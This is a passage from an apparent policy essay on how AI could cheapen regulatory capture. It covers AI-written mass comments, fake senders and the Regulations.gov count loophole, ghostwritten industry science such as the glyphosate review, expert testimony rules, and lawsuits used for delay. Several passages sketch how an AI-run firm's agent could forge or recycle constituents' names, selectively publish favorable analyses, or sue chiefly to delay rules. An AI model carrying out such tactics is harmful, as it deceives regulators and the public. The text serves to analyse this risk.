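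Cheap tools also don't solve the problem Stigler described, that consumers who each lose a few dollars have little reason to act. If a rule costs 10 million consumers $3 a year each, paying $50 for an agent to fight it would be a poor purchase for any one of them. Nonprofits already act for consumers as a group, and cheaper work would let them cover more rules. But a company could have an agent watch for every rule that affected its profits, without having to raise money or recruit members.

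Wagner has proposed that courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups participated vigorously in making the rule. AI would make such participation harder to judge, because a long, detailed comment would no longer show that a group had put engineers and lawyers to work on it.

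## Mass comments and letters to officials

A company that objects to a rule can file its own detailed comment and also organize thousands of short letters from members of the public, or from people who appear to be. The letters seldom contain new facts, but they may help the company by making its position look popular or by giving officials more to read than they can manage. An AI agent can write such letters for almost nothing, but each one needs a sender.

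### How much numbers count

Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law does not require a federal agency to consider how many comments it received on a proposed rule. Weiss writes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that an agency may also disregard comments that are clearly duplicates, irrelevant or sent under a fake name.

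The number of comments can still matter politically. Reporters quote comment totals, agency heads answer to politicians, and some state and local boards include elected members. An official who already agrees with the company can also cite the letters as evidence of public support.

A few hundred letters would stand out in most rulemaking dockets, the public files on proposed rules, but would hardly be noticed in the ones that make the news. Marcum and Paine examined 62,432 dockets from Regulations.gov, the website that more than 200 federal agencies use. The dockets contained 19.77 million published comments, or about 317 each on average, but a small number of controversial rules attracted a large share of them. Dockets with more than 100,000 comments are rare. Published comments rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, although agencies did not open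 more dockets. FiscalNote, a policy-tracking company, found a similar pattern in older data. The average number of comments per docket rose from 253 under President Obama to 2,605 early in President Trump's first term, while the median stayed the same.

### The net neutrality docket

The largest known case of fake comments came before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021), citing an investigation by New York's attorney general, reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received were fake.

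About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a $4.2 million campaign for repeal run by Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T and Comcast. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit real consumers with gift cards and sweepstakes entries. Common Dreams (2021) quotes the investigators' finding that nearly all of these firms made up the consumers' responses. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) adds that there was no evidence that the broadband companies knew. The companies paid roughly 50 cents a comment for what they thought was the consent of real people, but the marketing firms found it easier to fake that consent. Three of the firms later had to give up $4.4 million in penalties and profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

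The campaign's effect is doubtful, because the other side had slightly more fake comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of the 9.3 million fake comments supporting net neutrality. The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal, which its chairman already supported. The investigators claimed only that many of the industry's comments gave the FCC "cover" for its decision. The campaign also produced 500,000 fabricated letters to Congress, according to *New York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme* (2021), a statement by Free Press, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality.

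Most of the fakes were easy to spot afterwards. Weiss describes one campaign whose software built sentences from interchangeable phrases. Eight slots with three options each give 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of a sentence, all with the same structure. At least ten comments came from "Elvis Presley". Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University note in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that only 6% of the comments were unique.

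### Letters written by AI

In October 2019, Weiss tested whether AI could avoid this repetition. The federal government was inviting comments on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments about similar requests from other states. It produced 179,034 different comments. He read about 2,000 of them, picked 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and had a program submit them over four days. After 897 submissions, the website seems to have blocked his computer, so the program sent the rest through internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.

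Weiss's comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the government received. Some made arguments like those that had already persuaded courts to block work requirements in other states. Others described invented experiences, such as 35 years as a social worker. Weiss then asked 108 people who had passed a screening test to distinguish his comments from the others. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. He told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them, so the experiment did not measure their effect on the decision. He had also rejected about half of the comments he read, but current models would need much less selection.

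Kreps and Kriner tested AI-written letters on state legislators in 2020. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers gave these to GPT-3 as examples. They then sent about 7,200 legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The response rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. The gap was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and there was no significant difference on gun control, health or education.

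A reply suggests that the office believed the sender was a real constituent, but it does not show that the legislator changed position. Some emails contained mistakes that revealed a model had written them, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but better writing would not fool the legislators who said their districts were so small that they could recognize a fake from the name alone.

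### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

Southern California's air regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, proposed rules that would have charged manufacturers fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. It estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before its board voted in June 2025, the agency received more than 20,000 emails against the proposal, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten.

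GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the chief executive denies the company used AI to write these emails, but that it sells AI tools for personalizing messages.

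Agency staff contacted 172 of the apparent senders to check whether the letters were theirs. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent letters, and three knew nothing about them. Even if these five were a random sample, the share of unauthorized letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who reply to such an inquiry are unlikely to be a random sample. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch. There were other suspicious signs. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written, and several emails came from the same CiviClick address under different names.

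The board rejected the proposal 7–5 and sent it back to a committee. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but he was promoting his own campaign. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Swaying two members would have been enough to change the outcome, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and LAist reports that some members cited the threat as a reason for voting no. Almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, according to Klink. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), two board members credited the more than 250 people who "spoke out" against the proposal. However, the Los Angeles Times put the whole turnout, including supporters, at about 250. In March 2026,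 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the campaign (CleanTechnica, 2026).

A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area involved far fewer letters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent at least 85 letters against a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The regulator's staff later recommended a one-year delay, but it is unclear whether the letters caused it. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and neither would say what the money was for. Takemura reports that ten people named as senders of letters in the Bay Area told the San Francisco Chronicle they had sent nothing.

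Local officials can sometimes discover a fake message by replying to it. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes a similar problem with apparently fake letters against renewable energy and calls for a crackdown.

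### A comment total that anyone could inflate

Until September 2026, a single commenter could inflate a federal docket's comment count on Regulations.gov without faking any letters. When a commenter attached a file, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person and, if so, from how many. The site added the answer, which could be any number up to 999,999, to the docket's total of comments received. This made sense for a petition with thousands of signatures, but the site did not require proof. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tested this on a land management docket with 310 comments. They submitted one comment, said it represented 999,999 people, and saw the total pass one million the next day.

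The flaw probably misled the press about a much more important docket. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed giving political appointees more control over federal research grants. The New York Times and other outlets reported that the proposal had received 500,000 comments, and McKenzie (2026) gave the figure as 496,769. OMB had posted 164,654 by October, about a third as many. Haddad and Marcum guessed too low in July, when they put the true number close to the 50,000 or so then posted. It is unclear who raised the total, or whether they meant to mislead anyone.

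The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4 and rewrote the description of the total on September 10. It did not correct the old totals, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad 2026). Marcum and Haddad compared comments received with comments posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most totals matched closely, but a safety order for one Airbus model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted.

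A reader who replied to Haddad and Marcum's original post had audited attachments from 2005 to 2020 whose submitters claimed to be representing more than 99 comments. He found no inflated numbers from legitimate organizations and suggested that this was because they did not want agencies to catch them lying. A new AI-run firm may have less of a reputation to protect.

### Volume as a burden

Identical letters add little work because an agency can group them. Marcum and Haddad note that the EPA posts one representative letter for thousands of identical ones. Letters that AI has varied are harder to group by eye, though agencies' own AI tools may be able to sort them. A firm would keep officials busier by filing detailed technical comments, since each new objection may need its own answer.

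A small example from Ireland shows how long AI-written submissions can strain an office. The Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals when public bodies refuse requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes an official saying that some appeals were so long that staff were "at risk of missing something". Appellants must now use the post or an online form that limits the number of words. Each appeal also carries a €50 fee, so 1,000 appeals would cost €50,000 in fees, however little it cost to write them with AI. The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals, and its problem seems to have been ordinary people sending too much text.

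Overloading an agency helps a firm only if the firm gains from delay. A firm that sells gas heaters may benefit if a rule against them is delayed for a year, but a firm that needs a permit or wants a new rule to keep out competitors would hurt itself.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements in government procedure, is studying how agencies handle comments, including their use of AI. It issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). In October 2026 it asked the public to submit information by December 28 on how agencies collect, share and answer comments, according to PolicyRisk's *ACUS Assembly to Debate Four New Recommendations* (2026). New recommendations are probably at least a year away, since the full membership will consider the project in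 December 2027 or June 2028, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026).

### Why senders are scarcer than letters

The limit on mass comments and letters is the number of real people who will sign them. The net neutrality campaign had plenty of text but paid for names. If CiviClick's account is accurate, it had to contact about 25 people for every email it produced. An AI agent could write a million different letters overnight, but it would have to invent the senders, steal names or persuade real people to take part.

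Agencies could make invented and stolen names much harder to use by checking commenters' identities at submission. The Southern California regulator is considering a secure comment portal. Checking afterwards works badly because most people do not reply to requests for confirmation. If the regulator had discarded every letter in its sample that the sender did not confirm, it would have kept two of 172 and probably thrown away many genuine ones. Stricter checks at submission would also discourage some real commenters, especially people who fear retaliation or have trouble with online forms.

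An AI-run firm could avoid forgery by recruiting real supporters from among its customers, since it may have no employees to ask. Its agent could ask each customer how a proposed rule would affect them, draft a letter from the answers and send it only after the customer approved the text. A hypothetical firm with 200,000 customers would have 2,000 different letters from real people if 1% agreed, which would be a large number in most dockets. A firm with a dozen corporate clients could not do the same. It could pay an outside company to find supporters, but would have to check the names itself, since a supplier paid per name has an incentive to make them up.

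Such a campaign would be much closer to ordinary politics than to fraud. Officials would learn that 2,000 people had agreed to object, but not how many would have objected without being asked or how strongly they felt. If the agent told customers only about the rule's costs, the letters could be authentic and still mislead officials about what an informed public would want.

A firm can also use a real supporter's name more than once. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a person register one objection to housing projects and then automatically submits it for every project under review. An AI-run firm could similarly ask customers for standing permission to comment in their names on any rule that might raise its prices. If 2,000 customers agreed, their names could appear in hundreds of dockets, including many about rules they had never heard of, and all of them would pass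 an agency's check that the commenters were real people.

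## Industry-funded research and expert testimony

One respected scientist can sway a regulator more than thousands of letters from the public. Companies have long paid for research that casts doubt on evidence against their products and looked for people with independent reputations to present it. An AI-run firm could do much of the research and nearly all of the writing itself, but it would still need such people to present the findings.

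### How companies manufacture doubt

Manufactured doubt is a company's effort to make evidence of harm look weaker than it is, usually to delay regulation. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the method to the tobacco industry. In December 1953, after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused tumors in mice, the heads of large US tobacco companies met a public relations firm in New York and agreed to fund their own research. A tobacco executive summed up the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". A company using this strategy does not have to prove its product safe, because an open question is often enough to make officials wait.

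Paying for studies lets a company choose the questions. Tobacco companies funded work on other possible causes of disease, such as stress and heredity. Much of this science was sound, which made it more useful to the companies, since each additional cause made smoking look less important. R.J. Reynolds spent $45 million on medical research at universities and hired Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, to help direct the money. Respected academics published the results under their own names, and some of them could later serve as witnesses. The industry then cited the research to officials, courts and the press as a reason not to act yet.

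A company can also attack studies that hurt it. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) describes how the chemical company Monsanto organized a letter campaign asking a journal to retract a 2012 study of rats that ate its products. The journal's editor, who had a consulting agreement with Monsanto at $400 an hour, withdrew the study as inconclusive, though he found no fraud. Many academics had also criticized the study, and another journal republished it.

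### How much funding changes results

The best measurements of funding bias come from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled earlier comparisons between manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies and those with other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often.

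Some of the gap may arise because companies pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks for poor methods did not explain the gap. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including framing the question, analyzing the data and selecting which results to publish.

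Selective publication can mislead a regulator even if none of the data is falsified. Suppose a chemical causes harm, and a small study has a 50% chance of detecting it. A company that runs six such studies can expect three to find no harm, and the chance that at least one finds none is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. If the company publishes only the studies that found no harm, the regulator sees several competent papers with the same result.

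### The glyphosate review

Agencies still disagree about whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the EPA maintains that it is unlikely to cause cancer in people.

According to a plaintiff's court filing, a toxicologist whom Monsanto had hired recommended in the 1990s that more studies be done on whether glyphosate damages genes. The filing says internal emails show that Monsanto instead looked for an expert who was comfortable with the existing evidence and could be "influential with regulators". It identifies that expert as Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College. *Brief of Amici Curiae Naomi Oreskes and Alexander A. Kaurov* (Oreskes and Kaurov, 2026) cites the filing in support of the plaintiff.

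In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of Roundup's safety by the toxicologists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under expected conditions of use. They thanked Monsanto scientists for their support in the acknowledgments but did not list any of them as authors.

The evidence of ghostwriting became public in 2017, when lawyers for people with cancer obtained Monsanto's internal emails. In February 2015, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens wrote about planning papers to counter the expected cancer classification. He suggested that Monsanto could save money by doing the writing, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. This is strong evidence, since Heydens had no obvious reason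 to invent it, but he was writing 15 years after the review, and his email does not show how much the three named authors changed. Bayer says that Monsanto's part "did not rise to the level of authorship", according to Undark (2026). Williams's college investigated in 2017 and said it found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghostwriting.

The revelation had little effect on the paper's standing. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports 614 citations. In a 2025 study, Alexander Kaurov and Oreskes found that the paper was in the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations, and that most policy documents citing it did so uncritically. The EPA cited it again in December 2017, months after the emails came out. Kaurov and Oreskes report in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on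 the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that some Wikipedia editors tried to mention the ghostwriting and others removed the notes. Editors who wanted to keep the paper as a source pointed out that it had not been retracted.

In July 2025, Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the paper. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the request, told Retraction Watch that he had received no earlier complaints. The journal retracted the paper that November. In the retraction notice, van den Berg cited the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unacknowledged co-writers, possible payments to the named authors, and their reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies when others existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

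In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 66 scientists in all, want the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that the notice identified no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviews with access to all the data reached the same conclusion. Two of the later reviews they cite have similar problems. Monsanto scientist David Saltmiras wrote in a 2015 memo that he "ghost wrote" one of them, although it did name him as a co-author. Krimsky and Gillam report that Heydens edited drafts of the other, which was described as independent and stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed it before submission. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the first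 review's publisher is now investigating it and another glyphosate paper. Authors on both papers deny any ghostwriting.

The 2000 review's effect on regulation is uncertain, because citations measure a paper's reach, not its effect on decisions. The European Food Safety Authority said that this review and another disputed one were only two of about 700 references it had considered on toxicity to mammals (AgFunderNews, *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*). The EPA told The New Lede that its next assessment would not rely on the paper (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). If that assessment reaches the same conclusion, the review may have mattered less to the agency than its critics believe. The case clearly shows an attempt to influence regulators by hiding who wrote the science, but it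 meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture only if someone also shows that the policy was wrong and that the paper helped produce it.

### What AI makes cheaper

In Heydens's plan, company staff did the reading and writing, and outsiders put their names on the work. An AI agent could do the staff's part by reading thousands of studies, drafting a review that emphasized the reassuring ones, and preparing replies to the journal's referees.

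In March 2025, the journal *Science of Climate Change* published an article disputing that human emissions are the main cause of global warming, with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author. The four human co-authors included Willie Soon, a longtime critic of mainstream climate science whose earlier research had received fossil fuel money. They said that Grok had written the whole manuscript under their guidance. Supporters promoted it online as a breakthrough by an impartial machine. Climate scientists rejected its argument, and Oreskes called the use of AI a ploy to make an old claim look new. Naming Grok as lead author attracted attention, but there is no sign that it persuaded specialists. Its authorship was not evidence of impartiality, because people had chosen its prompts and sources.

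AI has had a clearer effect on the number of papers. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, studied about two million preprints, or papers posted before peer review. After researchers appeared to start using AI for writing, they posted about a third more papers on a server for physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more on servers for biology and social science. The team inferred AI use from the text, so they may have misclassified some researchers, and those who took up AI may have been growing more productive anyway. Complex writing had been associated with a better chance of publication, but in papers that seemed AI-assisted it was associated with a worse chance, so editors can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful work.

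In a 2025 *PLOS Biology* paper, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues searched for simple studies that used a large public survey of Americans' health to link one factor to one disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 from January to early October 2024. The team checked 28 reported links to depression, and fewer than half remained statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many possibilities. The team could not establish how many of the papers involved AI, but the work is easy to automate. A firm's AI agent could run every plausible analysis of the firm's product on the same kind of public data and submit only the ones that favor the firm.

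Laboratory experiments will not become cheap as quickly. A two-year rat study still takes two years and needs people to care for the animals. AI therefore helps most with reviews, statistical reanalyses and critiques of other people's studies. These are often all a company needs to raise doubt. The 2000 glyphosate paper, for example, was a review.

### Who may sign a paper

Most large academic publishers do not accept an AI system as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many of them follow, reasons that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work, as an author must. An AI tool also cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. These are publishers' rules, not laws, so a journal can ignore them, as the one that published Grok's paper did. But a paper in such a journal is unlikely to impress a regulator.

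Publishers generally allow authors to use AI if they disclose it. Borgert and colleagues, for example, disclosed that AI had assembled their summaries into a first rough draft. Glynn (2024) analyzed 768 published examples of suspected undeclared AI use, most of them recognizable by phrases typical of chatbots. This method catches only authors who did not remove the phrases. An AI-run firm that wrote a paper for a willing professor would be breaking the rules on authorship, but readers might not be able to tell from the text.

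The firm could also invent a scientist. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Pacifici, 2026) relays a report that two invented people, "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen", appear as academic co-authors and fictional characters across hundreds of AI-generated documents. Models seem to favor certain names when inventing people. An invented scientist might get a paper into a careless journal, but would have no employer, earlier work or colleagues for an official to check. The firm would also be committing fraud, whereas hiring a real scientist is usually legal.

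### Experts under oath

Courts are stricter than journals about who may speak as an expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert witness to have relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and to use reliable methods. The witness swears to tell the truth, can be prosecuted for lying, and must answer questions from the other side's lawyers. Expert testimony can affect regulation when companies challenge rules or defend their products in court, and in the trial-like hearings that many state utility commissions hold before setting prices. Comments on a proposed federal rule normally require no oath, so an AI agent could file the same analysis as a comment without a witness.

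*Kohls v. Ellison* shows what a human expert risks. The plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes intended to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, but it cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He said that he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting, and that it had probably filled in citations where he had left himself notes to add them.

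In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected version. She accepted that Hancock had not meant to mislead anyone but found that the errors had destroyed his credibility with the court. The state still won at that stage of the case on other grounds. Hancock was publicly embarrassed in his own field, a penalty that a court could not impose on GPT-4o. The risk of such embarrassment gives experts a reason to check what they sign, and an expert working for an AI-run firm would have a great deal to check.

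A UK judge has instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026).

US evidence law does not fully settle what happens when a party presents an AI system's conclusions without an expert. Experts who rely on AI must show that it is reliable. But no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from telling a jury what ChatGPT concluded, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). An AI-run firm could try to use this gap by having an employee with no technical training read out its agent's analysis.

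A proposed Rule 707 would close the gap. The original draft applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules took public comments on it from August 2025 to February 2026. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters found the term too broad, and that they disagreed about whether a party should always have to bring an expert. Some thought independent tests of an AI system's accuracy could be enough, while others feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that current law already lets them do so, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

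The committee did not advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 in May 2026. Its new draft covers only AI and would "ordinarily" require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed the rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges must apply the existing rules to AI-generated evidence. Even if they admit it, a firm trying to persuade a court on a technical question will probably want a human expert, because its AI agent cannot take an oath or undergo cross-examination.

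### What a name costs

Large companies have been able to afford scientists who will put their names on papers. The Tobacco Institute, an industry group, paid the scientist Gio Gori $30,077 in 1991 (roughly $70,000 in today's money) to write a paper on tobacco smoke, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *Monsanto’s Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media*. The paper appeared in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, which later published the glyphosate review. Gori went on to edit the journal.

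Automating the reading and writing for an industry-funded review would make it cheaper, but the firm would still have to pay a professor to sign it. To use invented figures, suppose a review takes 300 hours of reading and writing at $200 an hour, and a professor charges $20,000 to edit and sign it, for a total of $80,000. If an agent can do the reading and writing for $500, the total falls to $20,500, nearly all of which pays for the professor. Ten reviews would still cost $205,000 and require ten professors, unless one professor signed several, which could make colleagues suspicious. Any of the professors could also refuse or later talk to a reporter.

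An AI-run firm could more safely fund scientists who already agree with it. Its agent could read every paper in a field, identify researchers who doubt that the product is harmful, and offer them grants with no conditions. The scientists would write their own papers and disclose the money. This resembles the legislative subsidy that lobbyists give to legislators who already agree with them. Disclosure would make some readers more skeptical, but the firm would not have to hide anything. It would still need to find qualified scientists who agree with it, which becomes harder as evidence of harm grows.

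### Cheaper checking

AI also helps people who investigate industry research. Kaurov told AgFunderNews that AI had "heavily helped" the study of the glyphosate review, because no one could read every paper, policy document and Wikipedia edit that mentioned the review. Kaurov and Oreskes are not toxicologists, and they chose the review more or less at random while studying ghostwriting. Similar investigations of hundreds of other papers may now be practical. An agency or a nonprofit could also use AI to find invented citations, repeat analyses of public data and notice when several "independent" reviews share funders.

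The retraction came eight years after the emails were released, which suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem. Kaurov thought everyone had assumed someone else would ask for a retraction. An AI agent could monitor court records and alert journals within days, though editors would still have to investigate. Companies could use the same tools against studies they dislike, as Monsanto did with letters, and overwhelm editors with detailed complaints.

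AI is much less useful for finding facts that a company keeps private. Reading alone would not have revealed who drafted the 2000 review, or which studies a company had run but not published. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how scientists do research, told AFP that such papers are very hard to unearth without going deep into litigation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made that litigation harder to bring. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the Court's decision in *Monsanto v. Durnell* barred state lawsuits over missing cancer warnings on pesticides whose labels the EPA had approved without one. Other kinds of lawsuit may still force companies to hand over documents, including an AI-run firm's logs.

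## Lawsuits against regulators

A company that fails to persuade a regulator to drop a rule can ask a court to strike it down. Even a company that expects to lose may sue, because a pending case can delay the rule or lead officials to soften it. Most of the work is reading and writing, which AI makes cheaper, but a company must appear in federal court through a licensed lawyer.

### Influence before a ruling

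The most direct benefit of suing a regulator is delay. A court can block a rule while it considers the case if the company seems likely to win, and an agency may postpone a deadline to avoid arguing over whether the court should do so. Filing the suit doesn't suspend the rule by itself. If complying would cost a company $5 million a year, each year of delay saves it that much, even if it eventually loses the case.

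A suit can also cost officials more than they can afford. Discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions before trial, is often one of the most expensive parts of a lawsuit. It is usually a minor cost when a company challenges a federal rule, because judges mostly rely on the record the agency compiled while writing the rule. It can be a larger cost when a company fights a fine. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) explains that *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) extended the right to a jury trial to enforcement cases that the SEC and other agencies had handled in-house. An agency with few trial lawyers may settle such a case for less than the violation deserves.

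Agencies also sometimes weaken a rule before publishing it because their lawyers expect a lawsuit. This effect may be larger than that of the suits themselves, but it is very hard to measure because it doesn't appear in court records.

A recent case in Colorado shows how much can change without a ruling. On April 9, 2026, xAI, a human-run company, asked a federal court to block the state's AI law, which would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI made six constitutional claims and called developing an AI model an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit, alleging that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Axios' *Justice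 Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules.

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested that the suit might lead legislators to amend or postpone the law, or the state's attorney general to stop enforcing it. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that a federal court then paused enforcement, and that a compromise bill would remove the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and move the effective date from June 30, 2026 to January 2027. These changes would give xAI much of what it wanted without a decision on its claims. But the law also faced other pressure. Jenner & Block notes that the attorney general was already skeptical of it and that legislators had already postponed it once.

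xAI's First Amendment argument is also open to dispute. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, argue that the amendment protects choices that people make. In their view, words that no person chose are a product, and the company that built the model should answer for them.

### When a lawsuit counts as capture

Many lawsuits against regulators are a legitimate check. Congress limits what agencies may do, and a court that strikes down a rule for exceeding those limits is enforcing the decisions of elected legislators. Environmental groups and workers use the same procedures to challenge rules they consider too weak.

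By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a lawsuit contributes to capture if it moves a rule away from the public interest and toward the industry. This is most likely when officials give way because of the cost of defending a rule, not because the rule is unlawful. One test is whether the agency would have made the same concession if defending the rule had cost it nothing. Outsiders can seldom tell when a case settles, because the parties rarely explain the settlement and no judge has ruled on the claims.

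A victory in court doesn't settle the matter either, because a rule can exceed an agency's powers and still benefit the public. A company that defeats such a rule makes the public worse off by proper means, and it is up to Congress to provide a remedy.

### When suing pays

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a person who could sue without a lawyer. Suing beats doing nothing if the chance of winning times the value of winning is at least the cost of drafting the documents, which AI reduces. For a company challenging a rule, delay has a value of its own. The company should therefore sue when

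*p* × *W* + *D* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the court cancels the rule, *W* is what that would be worth to the company, *D* is the expected value of delay and *C* is the legal cost.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of a challenge from $600,000 to $60,000. The table applies the condition to four invented rules.

| Rule | Chance of winning | Value of winning | Value of delay | Expected gain | Sue at $600,000? | Sue at $60,000? |
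|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions limit | 25% | $40 million | $2 million | $12 million | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting requirement | 20% | $2 million | $50,000 | $450,000 | No | Yes |
| Equipment standard | 1% | $3 million | $200,000 | $230,000 | No | Yes |
| Labeling rule | 20% | $200,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | No | No |

The company would challenge the emissions limit anyway, but cheaper legal work would also lead companies to challenge mid-sized rules they used to accept. Some of these new suits would have merit, such as the one against the reporting requirement. The suit against the equipment standard has almost no chance of winning, and 87% of the company's expected gain from it comes from delaying the standard.

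Lower legal costs also make threats to sue believable. Officials could previously ignore a threat to sue over the reporting requirement, because the company would have lost money by suing. With the lower costs, the company expects to gain $390,000 from suing, so officials may have to offer it a concession worth at least that much to keep it out of court.

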